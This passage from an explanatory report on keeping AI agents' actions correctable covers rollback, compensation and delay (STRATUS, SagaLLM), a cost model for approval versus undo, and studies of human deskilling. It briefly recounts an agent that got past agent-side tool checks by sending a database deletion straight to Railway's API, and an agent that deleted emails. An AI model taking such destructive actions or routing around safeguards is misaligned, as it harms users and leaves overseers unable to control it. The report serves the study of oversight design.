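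Either system would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the command had passed through it. But both check calls to tools described in advance, and the agent bypassed the tools Railway had built for agents by sending its command straight to Railway's API. A safeguard on the agent's side would have to inspect every command the agent runs in order to catch one sent this way. A delay at Railway applies whichever route the command takes.

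## Undoing an agent's work: rollback, compensation and delay

Railway's new grace period delays a deletion so that the customer can cancel it. Designers can also keep an agent's action open to correction by saving the earlier state and rolling back to it, or by following the action with a second one that compensates for it. Suppose an agent has to change a shop's website and email 300 customers to announce that the shop will close early on Friday.

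| Method | Example | What it needs | What it cannot fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | the agent saves the old web page, and the owner restores it if the new one is wrong | a complete copy, and no later changes by anyone else | what visitors read in the meantime |
| Compensation | the agent emails a correction | a second action that makes the result acceptable | customers who read only the first email |
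| Delay | the program holds the emails for an hour before sending them | an effect that can wait | mistakes noticed after the hour |

Only delay prevents the harm instead of repairing it, but it also holds up every correct action. An hour's wait is fine for a notice about Friday but not for a refund to a customer standing at the till.

These methods are older than AI agents. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. A long transaction can delay shorter ones because it ties up parts of the database until it finishes. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, with other people's transactions running in between. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions for the completed steps. But other people may already have seen one of those steps and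 acted on it.

Rolling back a whole system to yesterday's state also discards today's correct work. In 2003 Aaron Brown and David Patterson addressed this with an email store that let an operator rewind the server to a point before a mistake, repair the cause, and then replay what users had done since.

### Repairs that the system can take back

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites Brown and Patterson's work as the source of the undo in its system, which repairs cloud services without human approval. The system divides the work among four AI agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, and the software gives both read-only access. A third makes repairs and a fourth undoes them.

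Each attempt at a repair follows the same steps:

1. The software stops other agents from making changes and records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs at most 20 commands.
3. The software measures how badly the service is doing.
4. If the service has not crashed and is doing no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

The measure is a weighted sum:

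severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, severity rises from 15 to 30, and undoing the installation returns it to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that, between attempts, a failure is never more severe than when it began, because each attempt either ends no worse than it started or returns to its starting point. But the guarantee covers only what other agents see between attempts. Customers also use the service during attempts, so they would experience the severity of 30.

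The proof also assumes that every undo works perfectly. STRATUS approximates this by refusing some destructive commands and replacing others with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when an action affects an application's own data or the outside world, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

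### One repair, step by step

In one test, STRATUS had to fix a practice hotel reservation service running on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for managing programs in the cloud. The service had lost its storage classes, which are the settings that tell Kubernetes how to provide disk space. Its databases therefore couldn't start. The repair went like this:

1. The diagnosis agent traced the errors to the search and front-page services.
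2. The repair agent suspected a connection problem with Consul, the directory that services use to find each other. It declared the job finished without changing anything, but all 117 test requests failed.
3. It looked further and found a database waiting for a storage class called `geo-storage`, which didn't exist.
4. It created `geo-storage`, but with a setting for Amazon's cloud that was wrong for this system. The database kept waiting, and the attempt failed.
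5. The undo agent deleted the new storage class.
6. The repair agent started again with notes from the first attempt. It restarted Consul, then listed the storage classes and saw that all six were missing.
7. It created all six with the right setting. After a five-minute wait, every test request succeeded.

The undo in step 5 mattered because Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to that setting on an existing storage class. If the faulty storage class had still been there, the correct command in step 7 would have failed. The undo was also easy, because nothing was using that storage class yet.

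STRATUS was stricter here than the written rule. There is no sign in the record that the faulty storage class made the service worse, so under the rule it would probably have stayed. STRATUS removed it because the repair as a whole had failed its checks. This seems the better policy, since a useless change can still cause problems later.

The whole repair took 14 minutes and cost $6.70 in model fees, the most of any repair in that set of tests.

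### How much the undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures and also tried it with parts switched off. All figures below are for GPT-4o.

| | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRATUS | 69.2% solved | 50.0% solved |
| STRATUS with one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with repeated attempts but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
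| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, the agent solved nine problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, each new attempt had to start from the state the last one had left behind. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. The agent resolved eight of the ITBench problems by restarting the failing parts, which Chen and colleagues say may not work on real faults. Failed attempts at these problems rarely left anything that blocked the next one.

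Undo and retry also take time. STRATUS spent an average of 812 seconds on each AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the benchmark's own agent, and cost about four times as much. The extra money is trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but an extra ten minutes might matter in a real outage.

Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. Newer models probably get more repairs right on the first attempt, so they would need the undo less often. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that recommends this kind of rollback for agents, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from software repositories and test systems.

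### When a second action has to do

Kubernetes can return a setting to its earlier value, but an airline may charge a fee to cancel a ticket. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to AI agents that make such commitments. In its main example, a person approves a round-trip itinerary from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with a $5,000 budget. Agents then book the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home, and each booking has a matching cancellation.

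The system records which bookings depend on which others. If one fails, it uses this record to find the bookings it has to change. Suppose no flight home fits the budget and the system abandons the trip. It cancels the Cologne hotel first, then the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out. If the flight out has a $150 cancellation fee, the traveller still has to pay it.

Delaying payment would often be cheaper. The system could hold all five bookings as unpaid reservations, where the companies allow this, and pay only once it had all five.

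Chang and Geng's tests give little evidence about compensation itself. They used four scheduling problems, such as getting guests to a wedding on time, and reported no success rates. In one, an accident at 1:00 pm tripled travel times near the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 then planned for a driver to leave for the airport after 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what has happened can't reliably reverse it, which is a good reason to keep the log of actions outside the model. But although Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, they also describe another model's plan as feasible.

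Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach alongside POLAR on the same customer service tasks. It raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and Kang and colleagues caution that their version is an adaptation, not a faithful copy.

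SagaLLM also uses language models to write the compensating steps, and Chang and Geng leave formal checks of that code to future work. Until someone does those checks, designers should assume that a model-written compensating step may fail, especially if nobody has run it.

### What an agent remembers and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent remembers, such as its instructions and its conclusions so far, from what it has changed in the world. A program can always cut the agent's working memory back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some changes to the world. If Yue had reset OpenClaw's conversation, the agent would have forgotten deleting the emails, but the reset would not have restored them.

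STRATUS did the opposite in the hotel repair, reversing the change to the world but keeping the agent's notes. The notes helped the second attempt, but they also contained the mistaken theory about Consul, which led to the unnecessary restart in step 6.

Memory is harder to reset when an agent keeps it from one session to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on such agents, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a deleted record can survive in a summary or other material the agent derived from it. Suppose a refund agent misreads a rule and saves the misreading to its long-term notes. Clearing today's conversation won't correct the error, because the agent will load the same notes tomorrow.

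Few researchers seem to be working on how to undo an agent's work. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that the works focus more on storing and retrieving what agents know than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability. The survey is not exhaustive, and it covers research, so commercial products may offer more.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact reversal, those that allow only compensation, and irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme of R0 to R4 is similar but has an extra class for recovery that needs someone else's help. Zhai and colleagues then define a reversibility ratio for a task:

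ρ = (tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

One of their test tasks is to write a report and publish it. If each activity they list for this task has its own tool, there are ten:

| Class | Tools | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes nothing | search for references, read a paper | 2 |
| Exactly reversible | write an outline, write a draft, make figures, revise | 4 |
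| Allows compensation | send to reviewers, send to the editor | 2 |
| Irreversible | publish, submit | 2 |

ρ = (2 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6

A designer can calculate this ratio before the agent starts and use it to compare two sets of tools quickly. Removing the publishing and submitting tools would raise the ratio to 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and a person could do those two steps instead.

The ratio is a poor measure of risk, though, because it counts tools and not how often the agent uses them. An agent that searches 200 times and publishes once has the same ratio as one that searches once and publishes 200 times. Zhai and colleagues overlook this when they derive a minimum number of hard-to-reverse actions from the ratio. Their formula implies at least nine or ten such actions in a 13-step task with a ratio of 0.25, but the first eight steps in their own test tasks are all harmless or reversible, which leaves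 at most five. The ratio also doesn't account for severity, so an awkward correction email counts the same as a lost database.

### Changing the instructions halfway

Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds while an agent is working. For example, an agent may have researched venues, drafted a budget and emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides to have an outdoor barbecue instead. Their method looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't simply be reversed, in this case the email. It keeps everything before that action, compensates for the email with a correction, and replans the rest.

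They compared this with other responses in simulated tasks, using DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and a different model to score the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Steps discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on with the new instruction added | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
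| (Knowing the final instruction from the start) | 3.79 | 0 |

Rolling back to the point of conflict with the new instruction gave about the same quality as starting again and discarded far fewer steps. But the researchers always sent the instruction immediately after the first action that the agent couldn't easily reverse, so rollback never had much to discard, while a full restart had to repeat at least eight steps. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, starting again produced clearly better results than rolling back (2.48 against 2.07), and ignoring the instruction did as well as rolling back.

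The timing of a correction matters more than the method used to handle it. In separate runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, corrections added no overhead if they came before the agent had done anything hard to reverse. Once it had taken all such actions, every method ended with about the same quality. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. An agent could research the venues, draft the emails and prepare the payments, then send everything at the end. This gives the user more time to notice a problem without delaying most of the work.

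### Asking first or undoing later

A permission prompt and an undo deal with the same errors at different times. A simple calculation shows when each is cheaper. Let

- p be the chance that an action is wrong
- L be the loss if a wrong action stands
- d be the share of wrong actions that an approver stops
- c be the cost of asking once
- u be the share of wrong actions that someone notices and undoes in time
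- k be the cost of undoing one.

The average cost per action is then

asking first = c + p(1 − d)L

undoing later = p[uk + (1 − u)L]

Suppose one action in 100 is wrong and the loss is €1,000. Asking costs €0.10, which is about 16 seconds of work at €22.50 an hour. The approver stops 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Somebody undoes 90% of errors in time, for €20 each. Then

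asking first = 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.864 × 1,000 = €8.74

undoing later = 0.01 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000) = €1.18

If nobody notices any errors, relying on people to undo them later costs €10.00, and asking for approval first is cheaper, even with such an inattentive approver. If people undo half the errors, the cost of relying on later undo falls to €5.10.

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how well the approver detects errors. The next table uses detection rates from two of the permission-prompt experiments and keeps the other numbers fixed. The last column shows how many errors people must undo in time for undoing later to be cheaper.

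| Approver | Errors stopped (d) | Cost of asking first | Errors people must undo (u) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | €8.74 | more than 13% |
| Conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | €5.60 | more than 45% |
| Prompt with fuller information (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | €2.52 | more than 76% |
| Perfect approver | 100% | €0.10 | impossible |

The two percentages in each of the first three rows are nearly equal. When asking for approval and undoing an action are both small burdens compared with the loss from an error, undoing later is better than asking first if people catch more errors afterwards than an approver would have stopped beforehand.

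There is good reason to expect this for some actions, because an approver sees a command, while someone looking afterwards sees its result. Crane, for example, noticed within minutes that the PocketOS database was gone.

The burden of asking for approval can also outweigh the benefit. With the same inattentive approver, this happens when fewer than about one action in 1,360 is wrong. Most routine commands are probably wrong less often than that.

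A designer can also use both safeguards. With the original numbers, a prompt plus an undo costs €1.12 per action, only six cents less than the undo alone. With the better-informed approver, the total falls to €0.39. Both figures assume the two safeguards miss different errors. A mistake that looks fine to an approver may also look fine a week later, in which case combining the safeguards helps less.

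The same formula works for a delay, with a few changes. Cancelling an action takes almost no effort, so k is close to zero. However, every action incurs a loss from waiting, and u includes only the errors that somebody notices during the wait.

### Errors that nobody notices

The 90% in the example is an assumption, and the number a designer is least likely to know. None of the experiments on STRATUS, SagaLLM or mid-task corrections measured how many of an agent's errors people find afterwards. The share must vary widely. Almost anyone would notice an empty database, but the refund clerk's shop might never learn that it had wrongly refused a refund. For refusals like that, u may be close to zero, and a better prompt would help more than an undo button.

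Software can detect some failures. In another STRATUS test, every component appeared to be running normally while 115 of 117 user requests failed. STRATUS found the fault because it sent test requests as well as checking the components.

Even several checks can miss damage that appears later, such as a setting that will cause trouble next month. Chen and colleagues suggest that undo helps with such side effects, but STRATUS reverses an attempt only if the measured severity has risen. If a side effect sets off no alert and the repair otherwise succeeds, the side effect remains.

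A company could base the grace period on how long it usually takes to discover each kind of mistake. A shop that reviews its refunds once a month, for example, needs a longer one than Railway's 48 hours.

### People and work that the undo does not reach

The calculation adds up everyone's losses as if one person bore them all, but the user saves the 16 seconds and someone else may suffer the €1,000 loss. Recovering PocketOS's data did not help the people who had stood at a rental desk on Saturday without a booking. Their trouble belongs in k, the cost of undoing, but a company that counts only its own expenses will leave it out and rely on undo too often.

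People outside the company also have less chance to notice an error or ask for a reversal. If an agent moves a colleague's meeting, the colleague can complain, but a job applicant whom it wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. Rollback is therefore best suited to changes inside the user's systems. For actions that affect other people, a delay or an approval is fairer because it comes before any harm is done.

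The cost of undoing an error also rises with time, as other work comes to depend on it. Zhai and colleagues' scripted runs show this on a small scale. Going back to the earliest conflict discarded about half a step when the correction came just after the first hard-to-reverse action, and about two steps when it came after all such actions. Their method also cancels everything the agent did after the conflict, including bookings that the new instruction would have allowed. In the example above, k would have to rise from €20 to about €860 before asking first became cheaper. Correcting a wrong price that has gone into hundreds of invoices could easily cost that much.

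An undo can also erase other people's changes, as happened to colleagues' edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. The same could happen in STRATUS if a human engineer adjusted the same setting as an agent during an attempt. The lock in STRATUS covers its own agents, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for simultaneous changes as a limitation.

### Whether an undo button makes people careless

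People might check less if they believe they can reverse anything an agent does. These studies can't show whether that happens, because STRATUS worked without a human operator and a program sent the corrections in Zhai and colleagues' experiments. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which most of the programmers said they look more closely at risky requests. This implies that they look less closely at the rest.

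Taking less care over reversible actions is sensible as long as the undo works. In the example, the formula gives a limit on the share of wrong actions, above which asking first is better than undoing later. If people still undo 90% of errors, the share could rise from 1% to about 7% before reaching that limit. But people who stop checking beforehand may also stop checking afterwards. If they undid only half the errors, the limit would be about 1.7%.

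A company could measure whether an undo button makes people less careful by giving it to half its staff, planting harmless errors in both groups' work, and counting how many each group catches before and after the action. It should also test the button on a system that other people have kept using since the action. An untested undo may still make people less careful, and if it doesn't work, they would find out only when they needed it.

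## Learning: skills and corrections after the decision

A company that measures how many errors its staff catch has to keep measuring, because people working with AI may lose skills they no longer practise, or check less as they come to trust the system. The system can also change if somebody uses their corrections to adjust it.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

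The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate was 25.3% on days with AI. A clinic that looked only at the later months would have concluded that AI improved detection by about three points, although the doctors had apparently done better before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials overstate the benefit of AI for this reason.

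The study can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

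Much of the drop came from five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Some of the doctors may have had an unusually good autumn.

Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like, so it is more plausible that they looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made them less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Lost attention would be just as bad for the patient, but it should be easier to recover than lost skill.

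### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

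| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group had gained well over a year of experience by then, which could hide a loss. The trial would also have missed a decline in finding growths smaller than 5 mm.

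Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. AI might make doctors less careful only for as long as they use it.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. However, the study covered only one centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

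The claim that AI erodes the skills of experienced doctors rests on one study with serious confounders, and most of the later evidence is against it. There is stronger evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill.

### Learning to program with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

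The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be chance. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill people need to check an AI's work. The group without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

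The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
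| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who used the AI to understand the code learned about as much as those without AI, and those who used it to avoid the work learned much less. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the AI, so the high scorers may just have been more curious or more skilled.

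In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the blogger Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the experiment proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the AI group was no slower, and the quiz covered a library that was new to everyone, so it couldn't measure whether AI erodes skills people already have.

The quiz also came straight after the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students again after 48 hours. By then, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. However, the group without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may partly explain why they remembered more.

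Coding agents might make the problem worse, because they edit the files directly and leave people less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group completed more of the task and finished sooner, but understood their own code much less. When both groups had to extend their games without an agent, the agent group did only slightly better, even though they had started with better code. Participants still preferred the agent, although users who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand their code less.

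### Reliance grows with use

Even people who keep their skills may use them less. In an experiment by Zhang and Reicherts, overreliance on AI recommendations increased with repeated use. They expected this in long, tiring sessions, but it also happened in short sessions spread over a longer period. Their summary doesn't say how large the increase was. If the finding holds in real work, shorter shifts and regular breaks won't be enough to keep people alert.

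This is a problem for any design that depends on a competent final judge. A hospital probably tests its doctors' oversight when it introduces the AI, which is when their unaided skills are freshest and they trust the system least. It may then rely on that result for years.

Declining skill also weakens arrangements meant to protect people's independence. Independent readings of the knee scans were right 87% of the time, but if the doctors' own accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, the formula for such readings would give only 83%. The hospital might not notice, because 83% is still better than the AI alone.

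### What overrides reveal about the system

When a person rejects or changes an AI's answer, designers can use the correction to improve the system. Many would also like to treat an approval as a sign that the answer was right, but an approval means little if the person didn't check. Ignoring cases where people wrongly reject a good answer,

override rate = error rate × share of errors that people catch

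Suppose the refund system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The clerk properly checks one in five, chosen at random, and corrects every error among them. That produces ten overrides, so an error rate estimated from the log would be 1%, when the true rate is 5%.

The next year, the clerk trusts the system more and checks only one in ten decisions. Overrides fall to five per 1,000, and the manager concludes that the system has improved, although only the clerk's checking has changed. If the company retrains the system on the first year's log and counts approvals as correct, the training data will include ten corrected errors and 40 uncorrected errors labeled as correct decisions.

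Real people may catch even fewer errors. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands were typical, a log of users' rejections would include only about one in seven dangerous commands. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed people who program with AI. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though careful readers reported this less often.

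An undo is usually better evidence than an approval because the person has seen the result, but it is still ambiguous. Someone who reverses an agent's booking may have found a mistake or decided to travel in a different week. If nobody undoes an action, it may only be because nobody checked the result.

The company can better estimate the system's error rate by having a second clerk decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. At a 5% error rate, 200 cases would contain about ten errors, as many as the first clerk found in 1,000. The company can then investigate the cases where the second clerk and the system disagree, since either could be wrong. The first clerk might have approved these cases without reading them.

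### Stepping in as a way to learn

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats overrides as a way for people to learn too. An intervention here changes what an automated system does for one case or a limited time, after which the system resumes its normal behaviour. Intervenability means that the interface properly supports people in intervening, which includes showing them when an intervention starts and ends and letting them undo it.

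One of Herrmann's examples is an AI system that predicts equipment failures. An operator might use it like this:

1. The system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating.
2. The operator gets a spare pump ready but leaves the old one running to see whether the warning was right.
3. The operator temporarily raises the amount of fluctuation that triggers a warning.
4. The operator checks past failures to see whether the system would still have given a warning at the new setting.

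The operator learns how reliable the warnings are and how much fluctuation a pump can tolerate. But one pump that keeps running is weak evidence, so the check against past failures matters more. The experiment is acceptable only because the spare pump limits the damage. A doctor can't ignore a suspicious scan to see what happens, but could try a different threshold on old scans.

When users intervene repeatedly, the system may need a permanent change. Some truck drivers switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. If drivers press the button at every entrance, the manufacturer should adjust the assistant.

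Herrmann also recommends that people record why they intervened. In the refund case, a clerk who writes "the customer phoned on day 12" gives the shop a reason to connect its phone log to the system, while a clerk who writes "I felt sorry for the customer" does not. Recorded reasons also help prevent bad changes to the system, because frequent overrides can come from a mistake that all the clerks share. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision about permanent changes, and employers to back staff who reject an AI's result. The proposal is untested, and Herrmann knows of no system with a complete interface of this kind.

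### Keeping skills alive

Evidence from teaching suggests that AI can help people learn if it leaves the main work to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

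Feedback after a person's own attempt also looks promising. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But feedback has to be concrete enough to use. In a third trial, students who got only questions for reflection often failed to act on them.

These trials involved learners, and much less is known about how experts keep a skill. Regular practice without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later procedures without it, and if AI caused their decline, that practice did not prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors who miss an adenoma when working without AI usually don't find out. A clinic could have the AI analyse the recording afterwards and show the doctor what it would have marked.

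Practising without AI on real patients also puts them at risk. On a day without AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors would have found a polyp in about eight fewer patients per 100. They could practise on recorded examinations instead.

Process-oriented support might slow the loss by keeping people involved in every decision. Zhang and Reicherts expect it to prevent overreliance from growing, but the cockpit and investment studies they cite were too short to show this.

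Employers have to test people without AI to see whether any approach works. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who used AI on logic puzzles did better with it than they later did alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in skill. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to reveal the difference.

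Practice finding an AI's mistakes could also help. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students said that working with deliberately faulty AI code gave them practice in reading and repairing programs. The study reports their impressions rather than a measured improvement.

### Skills that can lapse

There is a reasonable case for letting some skills lapse. Practice takes time that people could spend on something else, and few offices make accountants add columns by hand in case the software fails. Anthropic expects that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less as AI writes more of it. Where an AI is clearly better than a person, keeping the person skilled enough to overrule it may do harm, because people with the final say also reject good answers. Under the strongest version of this view, a hospital would remove the doctor from such decisions and spend the training money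 on monitoring the AI.

This works for a skill that nobody needs when the AI fails. A programmer who forgets a command can look it up in seconds, but one who can't debug may not notice that anything is wrong. An AI that rarely fails can still leave people unprepared, because they get very little practice in handling failures, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants.

Before letting a skill lapse, an employer therefore has to decide what will catch the AI's errors. Automatic tests might do it, or a delay long enough for the results to show, or a small team that stays in practice. If the employer still relies on the person who approves each result, that person needs to keep the skill, and the employer has to pay for the practice.
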